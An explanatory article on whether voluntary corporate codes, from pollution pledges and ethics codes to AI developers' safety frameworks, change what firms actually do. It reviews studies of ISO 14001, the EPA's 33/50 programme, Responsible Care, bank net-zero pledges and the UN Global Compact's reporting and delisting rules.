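# Whether mandatory disclosure makes voluntary corporate codes change practice

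## What voluntary codes are, and how a change in practice is measured

A voluntary code is a set of rules or promises that a firm adopts without being legally required to. Companies have written or signed such codes on pollution, working conditions, bribery and consumer protection for decades, and since 2023 several developers of the most advanced AI systems have written them about the risks of their models. People have long disputed whether codes change what firms do. They also dispute whether codes need additional pressure or checks to work, such as reporting deadlines, the threat of expulsion, disclosure laws or outside audits.

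Codes vary a great deal. For the OECD's *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001), staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, read 246 of them. Individual companies had issued 118, industry and trade associations 92, partnerships of stakeholders (mainly campaign groups and unions) 32, and intergovernmental organisations four. Labour standards came up in 148 codes and the environment in 145; taxation came up in one. The collection was not a representative sample, as the OECD staff warned, but it gives a fair idea of the spread. Three examples cover the kinds that matter most here:

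- A sustainability pledge: in the 33/50 programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Innes and Sam (2008) studied, over 1,200 firms promised to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants further than the law required.
- An ethics code: a company forbids its employees to pay or take bribes, say, and tells them how to report a colleague who does.
- An AI safety framework: a developer publishes rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, often in the form "if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then we will tighten security and access".

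Signatories are firms that publicly join a code run by someone else. AI developers usually write their own frameworks instead, and can rewrite them.

A code that is voluntary for the firm that adopts it may be compulsory for its suppliers. One North American retailer in the OECD collection made following its code a condition of business for every factory that supplied it, and reserved the right to drop any factory that broke the rules. A voluntary code can also be tied to a binding law. Any developer of general-purpose AI can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice, which is meant to help signatories comply with the EU AI Act.

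### Promise, report and practice

A code can change what a firm promises, what it reports and what it does. For a pollution pledge, the promise is the signature, the report is the tonnage given in the annual report, and the practice is what the firm actually emits. For an AI developer, the promise might be a statement in its framework that it will test every new model for dangerous capabilities. The report is the set of test results it publishes with the model, and the practice is the testing and whatever the developer does when a model fails.

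A company's code and its practice can differ in several ways. The best known is decoupling, which means adopting a policy on paper while leaving practice unchanged. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, applies it to the safety frameworks of AI developers. A company can also do more than its code shows. Some companies publish a short statement of values and keep the detailed manuals and training material in-house, so the OECD staff cautioned that the text of a code may show only the "tip of the iceberg" of a firm's efforts.

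A firm can also keep its promise without changing its practice, if the promise required nothing new. Of the environmental codes in the OECD collection, 68% contained a promise to comply with the law. Only 21% contained a promise to go beyond it, and 18% set measurable objectives. Among the labour codes, 24% mentioned monitoring. These figures are 25 years old, but they show why the number of firms that have signed a code is poor evidence that practice has changed.

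Zhu treats a commitment as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" down to "may". Zhu counts a revision as material if it changes the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who is responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence that follows. Under this approach, a framework could grow longer and more detailed while its commitments got weaker.

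Reports have a particular problem because the firm usually writes them. A company that starts to measure its emissions properly may report a higher figure even as its real emissions fall, while one that stops checking where it might find problems may report a lower figure without emitting less. Any study that measures practice by firms' own figures has this problem, and for many subjects no other figures exist.

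Little is still known about whether AI developers do what their safety frameworks promise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, which describe tests and safeguards that developers "intend to implement". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because no standardised external audit exists.

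### From a bare pledge to audits with penalties

The arrangements behind a code differ in what they require of a firm and in the consequences for a signatory that fails to comply, including by not reporting. The table ranks the main arrangements roughly by how binding they are.

| Arrangement | What the firm has to do | What a lapse costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | Sign the code, or publish its own | Criticism, if anybody notices |
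| Pledge with a reporting deadline | Report on its progress by a set date | A visible gap where the report should be |
| Delisting for silence | Report by the date or leave the programme | Its place on the public list of members |
| Policy disclosure by law | Publish its own rules or procedures, or explain why it has none | Legal sanctions for failing to publish |
| Outcome disclosure by law | Publish measured results, such as emissions or injuries | Legal sanctions for failing to publish |
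| Audits with penalties | Let an outside body check its conduct or its claims | Fines or other sanctions for what the check turns up |

When a firm only makes a pledge, nobody is responsible for checking whether it kept its word. A reporting deadline at least shows which firms fail to report. The UN Global Compact, a large United Nations programme for responsible business, also penalises such firms by delisting them, which means removing them from its public list of signatories. But a programme that delists members only for failing to report can keep one with a terrible record, as long as that member files its report.

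The two kinds of disclosure law apply to firms whether or not they have signed a voluntary code. Policy disclosure laws require a firm to publish what it promises to do. California's SB 53, for example, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. Outcome disclosure laws require a firm to publish its results, which lets outsiders compare firms. Under either kind, a firm may be able to publish something unflattering and carry on as before, provided no other rule forbids the conduct. Audits with penalties remove that option, at least on paper. A third-party audit, which is a check by an outside body, can also carry no penalty, and then it mostly makes the firm's report more believable.

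This order reflects force rather than results, since a law that nobody enforces may well do less than a programme with an attentive secretariat. Where joining is optional, more force can also put firms off. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe this tension in environmental programmes run by the US government, which must attract members while upholding standards. Lax conditions let in firms that want only the good name. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, separate a firm's decision to join from its later decision to follow the rules or shirk. They expect monitoring and enforcement to influence the second decision. A member that shirks undetected still benefits from the reputation that other members' work has earned for the programme.

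Four views divide the literature, and they differ mainly over how far down the table one has to go before practice changes.

- Codes work by themselves, because a public promise gives managers a target and gives customers and staff something to hold them to.
- Codes work if the programme polices its members, which is close to the position of Australia's competition regulator, whose guidance in the ACCC's *Voluntary codes* makes proper enforcement a condition of an effective code.
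- Codes work if the law compels disclosure, since a firm with bad results can otherwise keep quiet about them, and the OECD's *Rules for the Global Economy* (1999) records similar doubts among campaign groups and unions about initiatives without the force of law.
- Disclosure itself needs audits and penalties, because a firm that writes its own report also chooses what to leave out.

### Selection, and a comparison that tries to deal with it

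Suppose the firms that signed a pollution code then cut their emissions by a tenth. That would be very weak evidence that the code worked, since they might have made the same cut without signing. Comparing them with firms that stayed out is better, but firms that join a code may already differ from those that don't, a problem known as selection. Innes and Sam found that firms were more likely to join the 33/50 programme if they operated in states with larger environmentalist constituencies. Such firms may well have faced pressure to clean up whether they joined or not.

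The usual response is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in affected firms with the change in unaffected ones. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call it arguably the most popular research design for estimating an effect without a randomised experiment. In an invented example, both groups start at 100 units of pollution.

| | Before the code | After the code | Change |
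|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Non-members | 100 | 85 | −15 |

The estimate is the members' change minus the non-members' change: −10 − (−15) = +5. Members did pollute less than before, and their annual reports could truthfully announce a fall of 10. But if they had followed the same path as everybody else they would have reached 85, and they stopped at 90. So the estimated effect of the code is 5 units *more* pollution. (That could happen in real life if, say, membership satisfied critics who would otherwise have pushed for deeper cuts.)

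The two groups need not start at the same level. If members had gone from 120 to 110 and non-members from 100 to 85, the estimate would still be +5. Comparing only the final year would show a gap of 25, but 20 of that was there at the start, and the subtraction removes it.

The method relies on an assumption called parallel trends, which means that without the code, the average pollution of members and non-members would have changed by the same amount. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain which differences between the groups this allows. A firm's pollution can be treated as the sum of a fixed level specific to that firm, a shift that all firms share in a given year, and a change specific to that firm. Members may differ from non-members in the fixed level but not, on average, in the firm-specific change. Nobody can check this directly,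 because we can't observe what members would have done had they never joined.

The parallel trends assumption can fail for many reasons when firms choose whether to join. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) derives the conditions the assumption requires under different reasons for joining, and two of its cases fit voluntary codes well.

In one, firms join because they expect the benefits of membership to outweigh the burdens. A company about to close a dirty old plant can sign without changing its plans and get credit for a rapid fall in pollution that would have happened anyway. A company about to expand may sign because it expects criticism. If most members in the invented example were expanding, and would have cut pollution only to 95 without the code, then the code reduced their pollution by 5 units, but the method still estimates a rise of 5. If most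 were closing old plants and would have reached 75, the code raised their pollution by 15 units, and the estimate is far too low.

In the other case, firms join because of their past results, for example after a spill or a bad year. If bad years tend to pass, pollution would have fallen without the code, and the estimate wrongly includes that recovery in the code's effect. The estimate is valid only if a bad year predicts neither a fall nor a further rise in pollution. Ghanem and colleagues also prove that a researcher who allows for every possible reason for joining can rely on parallel trends only if, without the code, every firm's pollution would have changed by the same amount.

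Researchers commonly check whether members and non-members followed similar trends in the years before the code. This check is useful but limited. Roth and colleagues point out that such tests often have little power to detect a real difference, and that reporting only the studies that pass also distorts the evidence. They describe an alternative, which is to ask how far the trends would have to diverge for reasons other than the code to overturn the result. Suppose the gap between the groups never drifted by more than 3 units over a comparable period before the code, and assume it would have drifted by no more than that afterwards without the code. The estimate of +5 then becomes a range from +2 to +8, before any allowance for sampling error, so the effect is still positive. If the earlier drift had been as large as 6, the range would run from -1 to +11 and would no longer rule out a negative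 effect.

Two further assumptions matter especially for codes. The first is that the code has no effect before it starts. If a firm delays a planned cut in pollution until after it signs so that the cut will count, its "before" figure is inflated and the code looks more effective than it is. The second is that the code does not affect firms outside it. If non-members copy the members' cleaner methods, the comparison group also improves and the estimate understates the code's effect.

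A disclosure law reduces the selection problem because legislators, rather than the firms themselves, decide which firms it covers. Some of the problem remains, since the firms covered are often the largest, and their practices may change differently from those of small firms even without the law. The effect of a law is harder to measure among AI developers. Roth and colleagues note that standard methods can perform poorly when only a few units receive the treatment, and only about a dozen developers have safety frameworks. According to Zhu, every major developer of frontier models now publishes one, which leaves hardly any developers for a comparison group.

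## Whether codes change practice without any duty to report

Some voluntary codes seem to change what firms do even without any duty to report, but the evidence is mixed and the good results are conditional. The most encouraging large study concerns an environmental standard whose members pay for an outside audit. The best-studied industry-run code did not measurably cut its members' pollution and may have raised it.

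Most of the strong evidence comes from American factories. Since 1987 the US government has collected their reports of toxic emissions in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, an early example of outcome disclosure. None of the environmental codes below required members to publish their results, but the law already required this for toxic emissions. The studies therefore show what a code adds among firms whose emissions are already public. It is much harder to know how codes work among firms that can keep their results secret, because researchers have so little to measure.

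### Why a firm might keep a promise that nobody enforces

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) gives the best-known theory for the favourable view. It treats a code as a club whose members share the code's good name. Economists call such a benefit a club good, because members can share it without using it up, while outsiders get none of it.

Suppose a factory could install a filter that costs $100,000 and saves $60,000 in materials. The firm won't buy it for the savings alone, and its neighbours would give the firm no credit because they can't see inside the factory. If a code requires the filter, and the code's badge is worth $50,000 in goodwill from customers, neighbours and regulators, the firm gains $10,000 by joining and buying the filter, and the neighbours get cleaner air.

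Potoski and Prakash count an action as the effect of a code only if the firm would not have taken it otherwise. If the filter had saved $120,000, the firm would have bought it even without the badge. Their theory also implies a limit on how far a code can spread, because a badge is valuable only if it distinguishes a firm from others that lack it.

Firms may have other motives too. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, list several ways a trade association might influence its members without formal penalties. One is embarrassment, for instance when the head of a lagging company sits through a comparison with competitors in a closed meeting. Another is learning, since members can show each other methods that cut pollution and save money. A code can also change what people inside a firm regard as part of their job, which could matter a good deal to an engineer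 who needs an argument to persuade her manager to fix a leak.

Firms may also follow a code to forestall regulation, in which case it might work even if many members do nothing. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, describes a theoretical model by the economists Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of firms cut their pollution while others free-ride, benefiting from the programme without doing the work. The firms that cut pollution do so because the programme's collapse would bring stricter rules that would cost them more.

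### ISO 14001 and compliance with the law

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities, and set up a way of correcting problems. The standard does not limit pollution or require a facility to show that it breaks the law less often than before. Potoski and Prakash estimate that setting up the system and having an outsider audit it initially costs from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility.

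The study covered 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air laws, of which 151 had a certificate by December 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. This outcome has an advantage over most because government officials determine it rather than the firm.

Certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance, compared with 12.5% for other facilities, a difference of about four days a year. These figures don't quite match the paper's summary statistics, which give 11.4% as the average for all facilities. After Potoski and Prakash adjusted for selection, the estimated effect grew to about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

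Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from adjusting for which facilities joined. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to join. The model predicted a 1.8% chance of joining for a facility that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996, and about 1% for one that had always complied or never had. Bad records also tended to persist. If members would otherwise have done worse than average, a small advantage in the raw figures understates the effect of joining.

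That conclusion depends on correctly modeling which facilities join. Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's emissions affected whether it joined, and affected its compliance with the law only through joining. They argue that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures and seldom limit how much a facility may emit. The assumption is plausible, although a plant that emits more may also have more equipment that could violate the rules. They got a similar result without the assumption, but that estimate relies on an assumed statistical distribution for the unobserved factors that affect joining.

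The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4 to 52 days a year. The study had no data on other voluntary programmes that the facilities had joined, so part of the effect attributed to ISO 14001 may be due to those programmes.

Still, the result held up under several statistical methods, and it was only slightly smaller among facilities with perfect past records. In their later book, Prakash and Potoski reported that members also polluted less on average.

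It is less clear why certification made a difference. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the management system catches violations caused by ignorance, while the yearly outside audits deter members from deliberately shirking. Their evidence that reputation matters is weaker. Only one of the three plant managers they interviewed thought that certification sent a signal to consumers. But all nine regulators they spoke to took it as a sign of some commitment, and facilities in neighbourhoods with better-educated residents were more likely to join. Perhaps certification matters mainly to regulators and neighbours, and consumers hardly notice it.

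Either way, this is evidence about a code with auditors. It says little about a bare pledge.

### The 33/50 programme

The 33/50 programme was closer to a bare pledge. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33% below their 1988 level by 1992 and 50% below it by 1995. Innes and Sam note that the agency described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get no special scrutiny for declining and no relief from normal enforcement for joining. Public recognition was therefore the main official reward.

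In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that US chemical firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid legal liability and the costs of future mandatory rules. After correcting for selection, they found that joining significantly reduced releases of the 17 chemicals the program targeted. Bi and Khanna, in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also found significantly faster cuts among participants, though the effect was weaker when they measured participation by firm. One possible reason is that some firms concentrated their efforts on a few plants, so counting all their plants as participants diluted the effect.

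Others doubt that the programme achieved much. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the Clean Air Act was already forcing firms to phase them out, so a participant could report a large cut that it would have had to make anyway. When Shanti Gamper-Rabindran left those two out in a 2006 reassessment and weighted the rest by their danger to health, the evidence that the programme worked was much weaker. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list her study among those that found such programmes ineffective at best.

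The favourable studies probably overstate the effect if they credit the programme with cuts that the law required. But some effect may remain, and because Khanna and Damon corrected for selection, it is hard to attribute their result only to the kind of firm that joined. Nobody can settle the question with new data, because the programme ended in 1995. Vidovic and colleagues call the reliance on 1990s data the "Achilles heel" of the whole American debate.

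### Responsible Care and the problem of free riding

Sceptics argue that if nobody checks, the firm in the same example can collect the $50,000 of goodwill without buying the filter. That is more than the $10,000 it would gain from honest membership, so club theory on its own predicts that members will cheat unless something stops them.

Besides cheating by members, codes can suffer from what economists call adverse selection. The firms with the worst records may have the most to gain from a good name, and if the code can't keep them out, they will join to hide among better firms. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, not just the firms at fault, which gives each firm less reason to make an effort. King and Lenox also warn that a code can work as a smoke screen.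 Companies facing criticism can all point to the same document, so outsiders lose what they could have learned from how each one responded.

King and Lenox tested whether informal pressure could overcome these problems. They studied Responsible Care, a code that the main US chemical trade association adopted in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another.

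The association made the code a condition of membership. The code listed over 100 management practices but did not require any particular level of emissions, and each firm set its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" with a programme to use less paper in its offices. Every year each firm assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. No outside body had to verify the results until the association later introduced certification. The association's stated policy was to remove persistent offenders, but at the time of the study it had never expelled a member for a lapse.

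The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The measurement took some care:

- King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
- For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, and compared this with what it did emit.
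- They averaged these gaps across each firm's facilities, giving more weight to larger ones, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

A facility that cuts its emissions still falls behind on this measure if its peers cut theirs faster, as in the hypothetical comparison of members and non-members.

Members were dirtier than non-members of similar size in the same branch, as adverse selection predicts. They were also larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, so some probably joined because they had a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

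Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This result disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160, so it was a weak test. They conclude cautiously that the code did not speed up improvement among its members, but they do not firmly claim that it slowed improvement.

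The industry as a whole, however, cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. Firms outside the code sped up, while members kept improving at about their old pace. One possible explanation, which King and Lenox offer, is that Responsible Care turned critics' attention to the firms that had stayed out. If so, the code did some good by pushing non-members to improve, but their improvement would make the code look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

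In a working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with selection more directly. They followed 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Among plants with similar past pollution and other characteristics, membership was associated with about 20% more pollution per employee. In the raw data, pollution fell faster among members, by 11.8% a year compared with 2.6% among non-members. But members' plants were dirtier to begin with, and King and Lenox had found that poor performers tend to improve faster anyway.

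To separate the effect of the code from the kind of firm that joined, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed factors that influenced membership without directly influencing pollution at a given plant. They used facts about the firm's other plants, and whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. For example, if Dow Chemical comes under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company may become more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member even though nothing has changed there. The approach fails if cleaning up one plant makes it much cheaper for a firm to clean up its others, though they found no sign of this in their statistical tests.

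With this correction, the estimated effect shrank to a 3% to 5% increase in pollution, which was not distinguishable from zero. The 95% range ran from a cut of 2% to an increase of 12%, so if the code did reduce members' pollution, it did so only slightly. Some estimates that let the effect vary between periods put members' pollution 7% to 9% higher than it would have been without the code, a difference larger than the sample's typical yearly reduction. The effect also seemed to depend on the plant. The code may have helped some dirty plants to improve, while cleaner ones relied on their membership and made less effort.

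Pollution per employee is an imperfect measure because it rises when a plant automates, even if emissions do not. Other measures also gave no evidence of a reduction. A later version of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used a larger sample of 3,278 plants. Vidovic and colleagues count it among the studies that found a voluntary programme counter-productive.

In a 2008 meta-analysis, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled the results of earlier studies of several voluntary environmental programmes and found that participants improved less than non-participants overall. The shortfall was larger in programmes that left members to monitor themselves. Pooling can't correct the selection problems in the original studies, but it makes it less likely that Responsible Care is unrepresentative.

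### Codes of ethics

There is more research on ethics codes, but it is weaker. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies of business codes in 2008. About a third found codes effective, another third found no significant relationship, and most of the rest reported weak or mixed results. Kaptein and Schwartz attribute the disagreement to inconsistent definitions, poor data and methods, and a lack of theory.

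Findings about codes depend on how researchers define their terms. One researcher may ask whether a company has a code, another whether employees have read it, and a third whether managers act on it. "Effective" might mean fewer bribes, or employees saying in a survey that their colleagues behave well. Counts of misconduct, like pollution figures, may also rise simply because a company has started looking for it. There is no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory for bribery or bullying.

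*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society in computing. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories, each ending in an ethical decision. Some participants saw the code and an instruction to consider it, while the others did not. The two groups' decisions did not differ significantly.

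Participants were randomly assigned to see the code, so selection can't explain the result. But the experiment tested only whether reading a code changes how people answer hypothetical questions soon afterwards. It didn't test what happens when an employer trains people in a code for years, or when a developer cites the code to refuse an order. The result is better evidence against publishing a code and hoping people will read it than against ethics codes in general.

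### Banks and net-zero pledges

Banks' climate pledges are a more recent test, with far better data than exist for most ethics codes. A bank that pledges to reach net zero promises, roughly, that by 2050 the activities it finances will add no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere on balance. It could work towards this by lending less to polluters, lending more to clean projects, or pressing its borrowers to change.

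In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez used European credit registers, which record individual loans, so they didn't rely on the banks' own accounts of their progress. Banks that had made a commitment did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted, relative to other banks, and did not increase financing of renewable energy. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets.

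The pledges run to 2050 and the study covers only their first few years, so some banks may still act on them. But a bank that planned to wind down its coal or oil lending over a few decades would normally have started by now, and the researchers looked where the first changes would appear.

### Why the results differ

The three environmental codes differed in what they asked for and in who could tell whether a member had done it.

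| Code | What members promised | Who could check | Estimated effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001 | To run an environmental management system | Outside auditors | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance |
| 33/50 | Cuts in 17 named chemicals | Anybody, using public emissions data | Disputed: significant cuts in some studies, none in others |
| Responsible Care before certification | To adopt over 100 management practices | The firm itself | No improvement, and possibly some harm |

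A measurable target probably helps, but it isn't enough. The 33/50 programme specified chemicals, percentages and dates, and the government already published each plant's emissions, so a participant that did nothing could expect somebody to notice. A member of Responsible Care could miss all its own targets without outsiders knowing they existed. Bank lending is easy to measure, at least for someone with access to a credit register, yet the banks' pledges appear to have had very little effect.

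The money and effort needed to join a code also matter, because they can put off firms that want only the name. ISO 14001 deterred such firms fairly well. Responsible Care came bundled with membership of a trade association, which companies wanted for its lobbying and public relations. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, having belonged to the association before the code existed raised a typical plant's chance of being in Responsible Care from 7% to 40%, so many members had never really chosen the code. On paper, its 100 or so practices were far more demanding than ISO 14001. But demanding requirements put off shirkers only if somebody checks, through some kind of audit, that members have met them.

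The threat of regulation is the hardest of these influences to measure, but it can make a code work very well. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators set up to police themselves. The scholar Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful. It had a powerful regulator behind it. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation or on pressure from campaign groups, and also need a clear, impartial way to judge whether members comply.

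However, a threat of regulation usually applies to a whole industry. If lawmakers say they will act unless emissions fall, firms outside a code have as much reason to cut as firms inside it. A study that compares the two groups will then find little difference, even if the threat caused large cuts everywhere. This may partly explain why emissions in the chemical industry fell steeply but code members did no better than other firms. If so, the credit belongs to the threat and only indirectly to the code.

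Political pressure can also work against a code. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks launched with United Nations backing in 2021, lost the largest American banks in December 2024 and January 2025, after Republican politicians had spent years attacking such alliances and suggesting that they broke competition law. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's central requirement, which tied their targets to limiting global warming to 1.5°C. More banks left over the summer, including HSBC, Barclays and UBS. In October the members still in the alliance voted to end it as a membership body and keep only its published guidance on setting targets. In terms of club theory, membership had become a liability for many of the banks, and they could leave with almost no penalty.

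## Whether a programme's own deadlines and delisting rules are enough

Reporting deadlines and the threat of delisting probably make more firms report, but there is little evidence that they make firms behave better. The best test case is the UN Global Compact, which has delisted more than 20,000 participants. The most careful study of its members' conduct found that, after joining, they got worse on the measures that matter most. But that study has real weaknesses and covers a period when the Compact took years to remove anybody.

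The Compact started in 2000. A company joins when its chief executive writes a letter supporting its principles (now ten) on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. John Ruggie, who did much of the thinking behind the programme, described its core as a "learning forum", where companies would share what they had done and good practices would drive out bad ones. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, call this a norm-based approach, which assumes that firms fall short mainly because they lack knowledge or contact with better firms. An incentive-based approach assumes instead that firms shirk when shirking has few consequences, so somebody has to catch and punish them. The Compact moved slightly towards this second approach in 2004, when it introduced penalties for members that didn't report.

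### From a missed report to delisting

The Compact sets out its current procedure in the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* and in its 2026 policy, which its German network publishes as the *COP-Richtlinie*. It works like this:

1. Between 1 April and 31 July each year, a company submits a standard statement of support from its chief executive. It also answers a questionnaire, uploads a sustainability report, or does both. The Compact normally publishes all of this on its website.
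2. On 1 August the Compact labels any company that missed the deadline "non-communicating" on its public profile.
3. The company can become "active" again by reporting late, as long as it does so by 31 December.
4. On 1 January the Compact delists companies that still haven't reported, and publishes their names.
5. A delisted company that wants to come back pays any outstanding fees and submits a new report and a letter of recommitment.

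The first step isn't hard to satisfy. The questionnaire asks for some numbers, and a company has to answer every mandatory question. But it can avoid further questions about a list of environmental topics, including water and air pollution, by declaring that none of them is material to its business. Under the UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025), a company that uploads its own report instead doesn't have to link it explicitly to the ten principles. Berliner and Prakash point out that the Compact does not verify the reports or have anyone else do so. It relies on campaigners and the public to spot false ones.

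Some reports are never published. Companies that joined the UN Global Compact in the second half of 2025 could keep their first report private. The Compact also doesn't publish the report that a delisted company submits in order to rejoin. Under the 2024 rules, a company that rejoined that year didn't have to file another report until 2025. So the Compact could delist a company for failing to report publicly, then readmit it based on a report that the public couldn't read.

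The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* says that the Compact does not have "the mandate or resources, to monitor or measure participants' performance" and does not aspire to become a programme that checks compliance.

The UN Global Compact has a separate procedure for "systematic or egregious" abuses. Anyone can submit a written allegation. The Compact's office discards frivolous ones, asks the company to respond, and may offer to mediate or refer the matter to another UN body. If the company has admitted the abuse, or a court or similar body has found it guilty, the office can delist it as a last resort after consulting the Compact's board. The office can also label a company "non-communicating" if it refuses for two months to discuss an allegation, and it reserves the right to remove a company whose membership damages the Compact's reputation.

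This procedure could in principle punish bad conduct, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. The policy asks everyone involved not to make public statements until they resolve the matter or there is an admission or finding of guilt. Berliner and Prakash add that the Compact's public entries on its members didn't mention complaints or their results.

### How the rules got stricter

The first version of the reporting rule was much gentler. A company that missed one annual deadline became "non-communicating", and one that missed two in a row became "inactive", which barred it from events and from using the Compact's name or logo. The UN Global Compact's *Global Compact Delists 335 Companies* (2006) announced the first large batch of inactive companies. Despite the title, these companies could regain active status by sending in a report.

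The UN Global Compact began fully delisting companies in January 2008, when it removed 394. Under the rule at that time, described in the Compact's *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures* (2008), a company was delisted after a year as inactive, about two years after the first deadline it missed. Berliner and Prakash also count the time before a new member's first report was due, and put the total at four years after joining, falling to two years once the Compact tightened its rules in 2009.

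By March 2024 the Compact had cut the time between a missed deadline and delisting to five months. A new member still doesn't have to report until the calendar year after it joins. A company that joined in 2026 and never reported would therefore stay on the list until 1 January 2028, whether it joined in January or December.

### How many members the Compact has delisted

The totals below come from the Compact's 2008 announcement, Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*, a 2012 statement by the UN Global Compact, and an earlier and a later version of the Compact's public list of delisted participants.

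| Date | Total delisted | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 630 | Companies |
| October 2009 | 1,005 | Companies |
| February 2012 | 3,123 | Companies |
| Late August 2024 or after | 16,141 | All participants |
| April 2026 | 20,587 | All participants |

These figures don't form a consistent series. The 2012 total goes back to 2005, so it may include companies that the Compact had at first only marked as inactive. The last two include universities, charities and other non-businesses, as well as participants that the Compact removed for reasons other than failure to report. Still, the pace has picked up. The Compact delisted at least 4,400 participants in the 20 months or so before April 2026. In all of 2014 it expelled 657 companies, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*.

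The older figures also show that companies could fail to report and remain members. In the first half of 2013, 3,288 companies were due to report, the UN Global Compact (2013) announced. Of these, 2,233 did so and the Compact expelled 99, leaving nearly 1,000 that had neither reported nor been expelled. In the first half of 2014, the Compact expelled 285 companies and the share that reported rose from 68% to 71%, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *UN Global Compact Expels 285 Companies in First Half of 2014* (2014). One would expect an increase if the threat of expulsion worked, but this one is small, and companies may have had other reasons to report.

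More recent figures suggest that a public label prompts some members to report. The UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* list had 4,923 names in late August 2026, a few weeks after the deadline, and 4,694 in early September. Most of the 229 that dropped off probably reported late, although some may have left the programme. Thousands more had until the end of December to report or give up their membership.

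### Who leaves

Rasche and colleagues (2020), in *Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?*, studied all 15,853 businesses that were active in the Compact or had been delisted from it between 2000 and 2015. Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. Firms were less likely to leave if their country had a local network, a national group that brings members together. A firm's location also affected its chance of being delisted, even after allowing for its size and sector.

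Rasche and colleagues also found that early members were less likely to leave than late ones. A draft of the same study, *A Resource Dependence Perspective on Delistings from the United Nations Global Compact* (2018), reported the opposite for the same number of firms. The published version deserves more weight, but because the result reversed after the draft, it may depend heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis.

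The finding on size has at least two possible explanations. A company with 20 employees probably has nobody whose job is to write sustainability reports, so it may miss the deadline even if it treats its workers well. Delisting it would then seem unfair. Or it may have joined for the logo, found that its customers didn't care, and lost interest, in which case delisting seems harmless. The figures on local networks fit the first explanation a bit better, since a network can help with the paperwork, but networks may also form where members are already keener.

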